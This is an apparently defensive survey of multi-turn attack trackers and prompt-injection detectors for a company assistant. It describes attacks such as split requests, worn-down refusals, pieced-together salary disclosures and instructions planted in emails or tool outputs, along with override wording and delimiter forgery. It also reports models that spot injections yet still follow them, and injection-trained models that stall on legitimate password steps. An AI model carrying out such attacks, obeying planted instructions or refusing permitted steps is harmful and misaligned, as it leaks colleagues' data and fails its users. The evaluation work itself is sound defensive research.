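If the current state has a similarity of 0.4 to the opening question, drift is (1 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.30. The assistant hasn't refused anything, so the refusal signal is 0.5. The total is

0.35 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.34

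The total is below the warning level of 0.45, but the disclosure signal is well above its own level of 0.20, so a company that watched only the total would miss the session. Nearly a third of the total comes from the refusal signal, although the refusals did not change.

Even the disclosure alarm comes a turn late, because the assistant should have withheld the grade at turn 6. Turn 8 lets the employee work out the exact salary, but it doesn't move the signal, because the signal counts only facts that the assistant states.

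The formula would also miss this session completely if the software tracked all twelve people in accounts whom the assistant listed at turn 5. Each person would add 0.75 to the denominator, and the disclosure signal at turn 7 would fall from 0.30 to 0.03. Mishra and colleagues' claim that the signal can't fall while the assistant keeps revealing new facts holds only if the set of entities stays the same. Scoring each person separately and using the highest score would avoid the problem.

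The reference software finds entities by looking for names in the assistant's replies, but the reply at turn 6 might be just "Grade 6", with no name to find. The company can do better by identifying the entity from the record its own search tool opened. Mishra and colleagues suggest a similar approach for companies that already label their documents by sensitivity, in which each fact gets the label of the document it came from.

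### CRA-Bench and CRA-Net

To test the signals, Mishra and colleagues generated CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 sessions with eight user turns each. Half are attacks, each paired with a harmless session on a similar topic. The attacks split a prohibited request into parts, wear down the assistant's refusals, or combine disclosures that are harmless on their own.

The weighted sum did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.598 on the 240 test sessions. At a threshold that caught about 90% of the attacks, it also flagged 67% of the harmless twins. It separated attacks from harmless sessions almost perfectly for split requests (AUROC 0.985) and worn-down refusals (1.000). For accumulated disclosures, the type the pay session belongs to, its AUROC was 0.159, which means harmless sessions usually scored higher than attacks.

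The paper's experiments suggest that the drift signal caused the poor result on these sessions, although the paper attributes it to the disclosure signal. The software did find more names and places in the harmless sessions, which discuss famous people such as Marie Curie, than in the attacks, which used invented people. But removing the drift signal raised the AUROC to 0.678, while removing the disclosure signal lowered it to 0.000. A user who collects facts about one person has little reason to change the subject, so a drift signal is likely to rate this kind of attack as less suspicious than a harmless session.

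Better weights helped only partly. On a later version of the benchmark with five types of attack, a search for the best weights raised the AUROC from 0.523 to 0.784. The best combination put 95% of the weight on refusals and none on drift.

CRA-Net replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network of about 52,000 parameters. After each turn, it updates a memory of the session using the three signals and five other features, such as the length of the reply and the number of new entities. This lets it learn that a small rise in drift matters more when disclosure is also rising. To keep the network from relying on session length, the researchers penalised it when its memory revealed the turn number.

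On the first version of CRA-Bench, CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.993 and flagged 0.8% of the harmless sessions at the 90% setting. Much of this performance came from memorised wording. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the sentences used to build the benchmark's sessions, the AUROC fell to 0.829. CRA-Net DA, a variant trained to keep the type of attack out of its memory, scored 0.919 on both versions.

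CRA-Net did worst on types of attack that were missing from its training:

| Type left out of training | AUROC, two other types in training | AUROC, four other types in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split requests | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Worn-down refusals | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Accumulated disclosures | 0.076 | 0.418 |

More varied training helped, but on two of the three types CRA-Net still ranked harmless sessions above attacks more than half the time. The company couldn't rely on training with known attacks to make CRA-Net detect a new kind.

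GPT-4o-mini perfectly separated attacks from harmless sessions in CRA-Bench using the full transcript and a fixed prompt, without any training on the benchmark. CRA-Bench is therefore hard only for detectors that use a few numbers instead of the text. Real policies are harder for LLM judges as well. On CompliBench, GPT-5 judged every turn correctly in fewer than half the conversations.

CRA-Net is also slower than it first appears. The network takes 0.2 ms for an eight-turn session, but computing its three main signals takes 73 ms per turn. That rises to 407 ms at 32 turns and 1,743 ms at 128, because the software recalculates the signals over the whole session each time. It could be much faster if it processed only the newest turn. In the same benchmark, a small version of Llama Guard 3 read an eight-turn transcript in 84 ms.

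### A tracker that only counts turns

A tracker can get excellent results just because the attacks in a test set have more turns than the other conversations. Mishra and colleagues also used a public collection of 1,800 conversations based on the CoSafe dataset. All 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so counting turns separates them perfectly. The weighted sum does almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.9999. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.659, probably because many of the comparison conversations are direct attacks, which a good judge would also flag.

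The researchers then compared the 750 attacks with 132 harmless conversations of the same length from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users have shared. The weighted sum fell to 0.083. Ordinary users changed the subject more than the attackers did, so they scored higher on drift.

The main test outside CRA-Bench used the same 750 attacks and 222 harmless ShareGPT chats, all with three user turns. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic sessions, reached an AUROC of 0.919. CRA-Net DA reached 0.929, Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695, and the smallest Qwen3Guard model reached 0.997.

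The paper describes these attacks as human-written, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *CoSafe* that GPT-4 wrote most of the text. They chose 1,400 harmful prompts from an existing collection and had GPT-4 expand each into a three-turn conversation, editing by hand only when GPT-4's safety training got in the way. The harmful question always comes last and refers back to an earlier turn. In one example, the last question asks for insults aimed at "a person with this condition", and only an earlier turn names the condition. A guard doesn't need to know the condition to recognise a request for insults. The test therefore shows that CRA-Net can handle attacks from a different source, but it gives little evidence of how CRA-Net would handle people who steer a conversation patiently.

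The threshold chosen on synthetic sessions was also a problem, as CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of these attacks with it, at a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The model ranked the conversations well, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold. CRA-Net DA was also sensitive to the choice of threshold. In a separate test on 1,000 harmless chats, it flagged every one at 0.476 and none at 0.492.

### DeepContext and its learned memory

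DeepContext works directly from the words of each message instead of three hand-designed signals. A language model called BERT, which the researchers fine-tuned for this purpose, converts each new message into an embedding that emphasises words typical of attacks. A recurrent network then combines the embedding with its memory of the session, a list of 2,048 numbers called the hidden state. For each number h in the state, the update at turn t is

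hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × cₜ

Here c is a candidate for the new value, and z is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace. The network computes both from the new message and the previous state. If the old value is 0.2, c is 0.8 and z is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. During training, the network learns which messages should raise z.

A final classifier receives the hidden state together with the embedding of the current message, so it can flag a blatant attack in a single message even if nothing suspicious came before it. The computation per turn stays the same however long the session gets, because the network never reprocesses earlier messages.

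In one conversation from the paper, a user asks a chatbot who has the authority to change its data, and the risk score is 0.07. He then asks, "Who do you think I am?", and the score rises to 0.54, which is enough to block him. The tracker stops him one turn before he falsely claims to be an administrator, but an employee might ask the company's assistant the same question out of curiosity.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. They tested it on 800 harmless conversations and 210 attacks taken from collections of human and automated attempts.

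| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Turns to detection | Milliseconds per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.24 | 19 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.83 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 5.03 | 125 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 5.73 | 317 |
| DeBERTa injection detector | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 5.27 | 4 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 4.56 | 81 |
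| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.12 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 6.09 | 43 |
| AWS prompt attack guardrail | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 5.61 | 235 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 8.00 | 77 |

A detector that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of 0.34 on this test. The AWS guardrail barely beat that, and Azure's did worse. DeepContext's lead is large, but its precision depends on the test's attack rate of one conversation in five.

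The four researchers work for Highflame, a company that sells guardrails, and nobody else has published a test of the system on these data. The paper also reports inconsistent speeds for at least one competitor. Granite Guardian takes 125 ms per turn in the table but 1,430 ms in the discussion, which calls the model unusable for live chat because of the slower figure.

The test data may also favour DeepContext. Two of the six attack collections and one of the four harmless collections also supplied some of its training data, although the training data excluded the individual test conversations. The attacks are also longer, with a median of seven turns compared with four for the harmless conversations. This difference in length is a milder form of the flaw in CoSafe, and a network with a memory could learn to treat length as a sign of an attack. Longer conversations also give any detector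 more chances to raise an alarm.

It isn't clear how much the memory contributes, because the paper doesn't report results for DeepContext without it. DeepContext also led on a test of single messages, where there are no earlier turns to remember, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for Qwen3Guard and 0.59 for Llama Prompt Guard 2. Some of its lead on long conversations therefore probably comes from the fine-tuned encoder and the training data.

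A learned memory is also hard for a reviewer to inspect, because the hidden state doesn't record which earlier turn led the network to flag a conversation. Nothing in DeepContext's training would teach it that a job grade is confidential at this company. Adding that rule would take new training examples, whereas a judge would need only one more sentence in its prompt.

### How early is early enough?

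Turns to detection is the average number of turns before a detector's first alarm. It excludes attacks the detector misses, so a weak detector can score well. Qwen3Guard has the best figure in the table, 3.12 turns, but that covers only the 36% of attacks it caught, which Albrethsen and colleagues point out were probably the obvious ones.

Mishra and colleagues instead report how many turns remain after the alarm, so a higher number is better. On CRA-Bench, this was 1.83 turns for CRA-Net and 3.65 for CRA-Net DA. These figures are not comparable with DeepContext's 4.24, which measures a different quantity.

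Neither average shows whether the alarm came in time. In the pay session, an alarm at turn 5 would be early enough, but one at turn 7 would be too late. The company should mark the turn at which harm occurs in each test session and report the share of sessions that the tracker stops before that turn.

### Why Qwen3Guard nearly fails one test and aces another

The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997 in one study, and the 8-billion-parameter version had a recall of 36% in the other. Model size doesn't explain the difference in results, since the larger version did worse. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also gives the two versions similar average scores on English prompts, 88.1 and 90.0.

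Part of the difference comes from the data. Qwen3Guard classifies the latest user message or assistant reply, with the earlier conversation as context, and in CoSafe the latest message is the harmful one. The harmless chats in that study were also easy to recognise, because the researchers had removed any that contained unsafe keywords. Albrethsen and colleagues used longer attacks, many of which spread the harm over several turns, along with harmless conversations that included technical instructions.

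The two studies also used different metrics. Recall depends on a fixed cut-off, unlike AUROC, and the two can differ widely. CRA-Net, for example, had an AUROC of 0.919 but caught only 20.7% of attacks. Qwen3Guard's recall and precision in the DeepContext test imply that it flagged only about 14 of the 800 harmless conversations (1.8%), while DeepContext flagged about 28 (3.5%). A lower cut-off for flagging might have let Qwen3Guard catch more attacks.

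Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and lets the operator choose whether controversial texts count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, switching from strict to loose raised the larger model's F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on one set of prompts and lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another. Albrethsen and colleagues don't say which mode they used.

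Qwen3Guard's near-perfect AUROC also conflicts with its false-positive rate in the same table, which is 100% at the setting meant to catch 90% of attacks. If recall stayed below 90% until the guard had flagged every harmless chat, its AUROC could not be higher than 0.95, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

Running both versions of Qwen3Guard on both sets of conversations and reporting recall at several false-positive rates would settle most of this. Until then, neither figure is a good prediction for an HR assistant. Qwen3Guard has a category for disclosing personal information, including financial details, but none of its categories covers a job title, a grade and a promotion date that reveal a salary only when combined.

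### TRACE: weighing two readings of the user

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, build the tracking into the model that answers the user. Strictly speaking, this makes it a form of training and not a guardrail. Before each answer, the model rereads the conversation and writes a short assessment in a fixed order:

1. It lists any signs of manipulation, from a set of eleven that includes claims of authority, gradual escalation and splitting a task into parts.
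2. It makes the best case that the user's intent is harmless and the best case that it is hostile, and scores each from 1 to 10.
3. It rates the risk of the conversation from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

The second step is meant to keep the model from reaching a verdict too soon. A question about explosives might come from a chemistry student, and a model that evaluates only the hostile interpretation will refuse too often.

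The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this, using assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then ran seven automated attack methods against it live, so the attacker could respond to refusals. The CRA-Net and DeepContext tests scored recorded conversations instead.

| Defence for Llama 3.1 8B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
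| Llama Guard 3, given the conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR, another reasoning method | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE also held up fairly well against two attack methods absent from its training, which succeeded in 20.0% and 19.2% of cases. STAIR did better against one method, Crescendo, where 10.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.2% for TRACE. The same training reduced the attack success rate on another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

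The assessments seem to follow the conversation. In attack conversations, TRACE flagged at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In ordinary conversations, the share stayed near zero throughout. But the requests in the last column of the table are single prompts on sensitive subjects, so they don't show how often TRACE would refuse a long, legitimate conversation about such a subject.

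The main obstacle for the company is that TRACE requires training the answering model, which a customer renting a proprietary model usually can't do. The company could ask a separate judge to write the same kind of assessment, but Miah and colleagues didn't test that. The assessment also delays the answer. It averaged 251 tokens in harmless conversations, which would take about 2.5 seconds for a model that writes 100 tokens a second. The researchers add that an attacker who knows the format could try to manipulate the assessment or avoid the eleven signs.

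### When changing the subject is normal

For a general-purpose assistant, the opening message is a poor reference point for tracking intent. An employee might ask about a hotel in Lyon, then parental leave, then a broken laptop in one session. All three questions are within the assistant's purpose, but each new one takes the conversation further from the opening message. At the threshold that Mishra and colleagues had first chosen using CoSafe, the weighted sum flagged every one of 120 harmless ShareGPT conversations.

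The reference can also be out of date. Mishra (2026) warns in *Conversational Risk Accumulation*, an article for software developers, that a browser may keep the first message of an old chat after the user has started a new one. He recommends storing the reference separately for each session and discarding it after a period of inactivity.

Mishra and colleagues suggest using recently retrieved documents as the reference instead. This handles the move from hotels to parental leave, because each new question brings in new documents. But the user's questions largely determine which documents the software retrieves, so a user who is steering the session would also shift the reference.

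This assistant's list of permitted purposes would be a better reference. The software can compare each message with HR, IT and travel and keep only the distance to the nearest one. That distance stays small when a user moves from a hotel to a laptop, but it is large for a history essay request at any point in the session. The comparison wouldn't help with the pay session, because all eight questions are about HR.

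The software should keep the disclosure record even when the subject changes. Otherwise, an employee could ask about the pay scale, then a printer, then Helen Marsh's grade, and the software would not connect the first and last questions. It could also miss the connection if he asked the first on Monday and the last on Tuesday. The company could keep each user's record for a few weeks, but it would then hold a list of the colleagues each employee has asked about, which is itself sensitive.

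The pay session has a simpler solution. Every employee can look up the pay scale, so telling one of them Helen Marsh's grade reveals her pay range, whatever he asked before. If the company adds an identifiable person's grade to the pay rule, checking the answer at turn 6 on its own is enough. Session tracking is more useful for combinations that nobody has thought to write a rule for. For those, the company could keep the disclosure record in ordinary code and have a judge reread the whole transcript when the record for any one person gets long. Most sessions would never reach that point, so their users wouldn't have to wait for the judge.

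## Detecting prompt injection in messages and documents

A session tracker needs several turns to work, but an instruction planted in a supplier's email can do damage in the first turn. When an employee asks for a summary of her morning's mail, the main model processes the planted instruction with the rest of the mail. A detector can help here only if it checks the email itself before the main model processes it.

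### How a detector reaches a verdict

The simplest detectors match patterns. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, describe one that removes invisible characters from a text and then adds up points for suspicious wording. An order to ignore earlier instructions scores 3.6, text that imitates a system message scores 3.1, and a request to encode or disguise something scores 2.8. Certain combinations earn extra points. A message that tells the model to drop its instructions and reveal a secret in code gets

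3.6 + 2.8 + 2.0 = 8.4

where the 2.0 is for the combination. The rules subtract points if the text seems to be discussing prompt injection for research or a class, unless it also shows signs of a real attack. A reviewer can see exactly which rules fired. But rules only cover wordings that somebody thought of, and a polite request to attach the latest salary review matches none of these.

A word-frequency classifier learns its own list of words and word pairs that are typical of attacks. It counts the words and pairs in each training example and gives more weight to rare ones. It still takes little account of context, so "ignore" counts much the same in an attack as in a note saying to ignore draft figures.

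Most downloadable injection detectors are small encoder classifiers. These language models turn a text into an embedding, which they use to estimate the probability of an attack. Developers fine-tune them on labelled examples. One such classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the software splits longer documents into segments and uses the highest score. Longer documents are therefore more likely to cause a false alarm. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of causing one, a ten-segment document would have about a 10% chance. Several other encoders read only the first 512 tokens unless the operator splits the text, so they would miss an instruction at the end of a long email.

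Generative guard models, such as Llama Guard, write their verdict as text. Their fixed list of harms is a weakness here, as it was for company rules. According to *PARSE* (2026), Llama Guard 4 is good at rejecting openly unsafe content but cannot detect an injection that mimics an ordinary professional document. Developers can remove this limitation by training a generative model specifically on injections.

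A judge model can take the user's request into account as well as the suspicious text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two general models the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The score comes from the probabilities the model gives to its first word:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Since the employee asked only for a summary, the judge can reasonably flag an instruction to attach salaries, however politely it is worded. But the verdict depends on how the operator phrases the question.

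### Why messages and documents need different detectors

The same sentence can be harmless in a message but an attack in a document. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account.

A detector for user messages has to pass ordinary commands and catch attempts to override the operator, while a detector for documents has to look for any text written to direct the assistant. Such text may be a single line in a long document, or invisible to a human reader.

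Flagging every instruction in a document would not work either. The travel policy consists largely of instructions to human readers, and some tool outputs contain instructions that the assistant should follow. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a password tool that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. Models they trained with existing methods to resist injections sometimes stopped at this step, even though the user had asked for the password change and told the assistant to finish it without her.

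Tool outputs also look different from messages. The helpdesk returns field names, brackets, ticket numbers, dates and perhaps one sentence that a person wrote. A detector trained on chat messages may never have processed text like this.

### Marking untrusted text

The software can mark all outside text, rather than search it for planted instructions, so that the main model can distinguish it from the operator's text. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft call this spotlighting and describe three versions. In each, the system prompt includes a rule that the model must never obey instructions in the marked text.

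- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between the words, so "book a hotel" becomes "book^a^hotel".
- Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which large models can usually read directly.

A test of spotlighting used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed the instruction in roughly 50 to 60% of summarising tasks. Adding only a warning to the system prompt barely changed this rate, while delimiting cut it by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about a document, attacks succeeded in 8.0% of cases with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

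Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them a great deal, although GPT-4 handled encoded text well. The attack success rates somewhat understate how often attacks affected the model, because an attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely. A summary that also mentioned the planted instruction counted as a failed attack.

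An attacker who knows the delimiter can include it in their text to make the document appear to end early. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against delimiting and suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. The chance of guessing a marker of k characters drawn from a set of N is 1 / Nᵏ, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

A secret marker prevents forgery, but the model may still obey text that is clearly marked. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) argues formally that, for any reversible marking, there could be a model that reacts to the marked text exactly as it would to the original, so the protection depends on an assumption about the model's behaviour.

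Later tests of delimiting support this. Dhouib and colleagues used AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test CaMeL. They found that delimiting raised the attack success rate against Gemma 4 12B from 39.5% to 43.9% and lowered the share of harmless tasks the model completed from 84.5% to 80.4%. Against Nemotron 3 Nano, the attack success rate barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.4%. *AgentShield* (2026) also found inconsistent effects across models, including one increase in attack success.

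There is less evidence about datamarking on recent models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant that inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email. The variant made Gemini less likely to follow planted instructions, but further experiments showed that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the attack. If so, showing the model where a text came from is a smaller part of the defense, and an attack that avoids those phrases might get through.

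Datamarking email takes little enough work that the company can try it on its own model. It should run any detector on the text before adding the marks, because the detector was probably not trained on words separated by carets.

### Fifteen detectors on tool outputs

Developers usually report a detector's performance on collections of prompts or documents. Liu tested whether those scores predict how a detector performs on tool outputs, using fifteen detectors and two judges, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

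Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the outputs. The data contained no injected instructions, so all 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, were harmless. The same method produced 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

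To get outputs with injections, Liu put AgentDojo's own attacks into the simulated emails, calendars and other data, and reran the same calls. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean run. Searching for the attack text instead labelled every example of one attack type as harmless, because AgentDojo rearranges line breaks in its outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write.

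Liu also tested the detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. The table shows the share of injections each detector caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. It also shows the share of harmless tasks in which each detector would flag at least one output at its default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo: caught | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | τ-bench: caught | τ-bench: tasks stopped | BIPIA: caught |
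| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 3.1% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 17.5% | 15.2% | 67.7% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 2.1% | 57.9% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 28.9% | 95.2% | 6.7% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 20.9% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 69.1% | 10.1% | 80.3% | 0.7% |
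| Qwen judge | 57.4% | not reported | 54.3% | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | not reported | 78.3% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would install PIGuard, which catches 95.1% of the injections in that benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is about 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. Even between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28, which is too low to rule out chance with fifteen detectors.

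False alarms were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. They build up quickly over a task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, and a task had about 3.5 outputs on average. If the alarms were independent, the share of tasks with at least one would be

1 − 0.699³·⁵ ≈ 71%

which is close to the measured 69.1%. These outputs contained no instructions. One said only that a password had been updated, and PIGuard gave it a score of 1.00, the maximum. Testing on ordinary prose wouldn't have revealed the problem, since ProtectAI v2 flagged just 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

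The detection rates are probably slightly too high. Liu set each threshold using the same harmless texts used to measure false alarms, whereas a company has to choose its threshold in advance. The attacks were all fixed texts, and an attacker who adapts would lower the rates. The AgentDojo test also had only 585 harmless outputs, so a 1% false-alarm limit allows just five false alarms, and a few unusual outputs can shift the threshold substantially. This is why the 95% interval for the Llama judge's 55.3% detection rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

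### What training data explains

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it, including whole emails and tables with planted instructions. The attacks in Liu's test were not among them, but they came from the same source as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of document, so PIGuard's training had in effect prepared it for this test.

PIGuard had also trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording didn't improve detection when the attack appeared in a new kind of text. Nine attacks is a small sample, but if the training had helped, PIGuard should have caught more of the attacks it had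 seen before.

Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Its training data includes injection datasets, in which Liu found no attacks copied from either benchmark. Like the benchmarks, however, those datasets contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles that of its training inputs.

This explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, but Liu could search the training data of only those two detectors, and the search found only exact copies. Wolf Defender's developers report a test built from AgentDojo's attacks and haven't published the detector's training data, so prior exposure to those attacks may have raised its AgentDojo score.

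The benchmarks' attacks also differ in their goals. AgentDojo's attacks all try to trigger an action, such as sending money, and mostly address the model directly. Many of BIPIA's attacks instead try to make the model do an unrelated task or change its answer. Apart from PIGuard, no detector or judge caught more than 39% of the unrelated tasks. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the attacks that altered the answer to the user's own question, perhaps because Liu's prompt was about unrequested actions and tasks. The attacks' goals, rather than the form of the text, may therefore explain some of the gap between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

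Horizon-Labs would be a sensible first candidate for checking helpdesk output, but it caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA, which contains emails. The company can't assume that the same detector will also work for an assistant that reads email.

Prompt Guard 2's detection rate can vary widely with the choice of attacks. It caught 57.9% and 69.4% of injections in Liu's agent tests but only about 1% in *AgentShield*, whether the text was in English, Kurdish or Arabic. Dhouib and colleagues tested it on two versions of InjecAgent. Putting Prompt Guard 2 in front of Nemotron reduced the success rate of the plain attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%, but it reduced that of the enhanced attacks, which add an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions, from 33.7% to 0.2%. Prompt Guard 2 apparently detected the added order much better than the harmful request.

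The language of a text can also cause false alarms. In *AgentShield*, ProtectAI's detector flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish texts and 75.0% of harmless Arabic ones. A multinational company that measures only its average false-alarm rate across all email could miss a failure like this in one office.

Small changes to how text is presented to a detector can reduce false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Neither change made an unsuitable detector effective. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections without the field names.

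Giving a small detector more information can make it catch fewer injections. Liu passed the user's request to Sheltron along with the tool output, a use its developers don't document. On AgentDojo, the share of injections it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Company documents contain many harmless sentences with suspicious words. For example, a travel policy may include an instruction to disregard last year's limits, and an IT page on phishing may include a sample phishing email. A detector that has learned to react to "disregard" or "system" will wrongly flag both.

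Akinrele and Gowda tested this by training several kinds of detector on 694 prompts from three public collections, then measuring them on new prompts from the same collections and on three other sets. The first set mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones. The second mixes injections with NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts full of words that are common in attacks. The third is a larger set of injections and harmless prompts that weren't designed to resemble attacks. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over three training runs.

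| Detector | Same collections | Harmful requests | Lookalikes | Ordinary injections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequencies | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| Word frequencies and trigger phrases | 28.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Embeddings | 50.8% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa encoder | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| RoBERTa and pattern rules | 56.3% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 11.8% |
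| DeBERTa encoder | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |

The trigger phrases were the researchers' own list of typical attack wordings. Adding them to the word-frequency classifier made almost no difference on the first two sets, but on the lookalikes it cut detection from 23.2% to 1.1%. The harmless prompts contained those wordings too, so the threshold had to rise until almost no attack scored above it. The full set of pattern rules did better in combination with RoBERTa, perhaps because the rules score several signs of an attack separately.

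The ready-made ProtectAI v2 detector, which the researchers ran as part of the LLM Guard toolkit, caught none of the attacks among the lookalikes at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at 5%. It caught 33.3% of the ordinary injections at the 5% rate, more than any detector the researchers had trained. Testing it only on ordinary injections would not have revealed how poorly it did on lookalikes.

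A simple classifier based on word frequencies had the best average F1 on the lookalikes, 0.81, ahead of both encoders. Akinrele and Gowda suspect it scored well because the attacks in that set share distinctive vocabulary, which an attacker could easily avoid.

These results are more useful for understanding the problem than for choosing a detector to buy. The detectors were trained on only 694 prompts, so they are probably weaker than commercial ones, and the texts are all prompts rather than tool outputs. At a 1% limit, a detector can raise only three false alarms on the 339 lookalikes. DeBERTa's 35.2% has a standard deviation of 19 points across the three runs, so its lead over RoBERTa with pattern rules could be due to chance.

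### Models that recognise an injection and still follow it

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether large models can recognise injections in web pages, which might make a separate detector unnecessary. Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a real website, but the researchers rewrote the page around it to protect privacy.

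Fifteen models processed the attacked pages in two separate calls. In one, the model reported whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it carried out a user's task on the page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether it had followed the injection. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged the injection in the other call. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5.

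The 74% figure probably overstates how often models recognise the injections they follow. Some models flag many clean pages too. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, flagged 68.7% of the clean pages in the format used for this comparison, so its flags are weak evidence that it recognised an injection. The comparison also included only pages that received at least four of six votes for containing an injection, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash voting twice each. This removed many of the injections that models find hard to recognise.

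"Followed" is also a looser standard than attacker success. In a separate test on 1,024 tasks, a program checked whether the attacker had achieved his goal. Unaltered injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 2.05% of tasks, whereas injections were followed on 19.74% of pages in the other test.

Still, the result is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even if the same model does both jobs. In a separate call, the model only has to decide whether the email contains an injection, and ordinary software can then keep a flagged email from reaching the assistant. If the system prompt instead asks the assistant to watch for injections, the assistant has to notice the attack and resist it in the same call, and it may notice the attack but fail to resist it.

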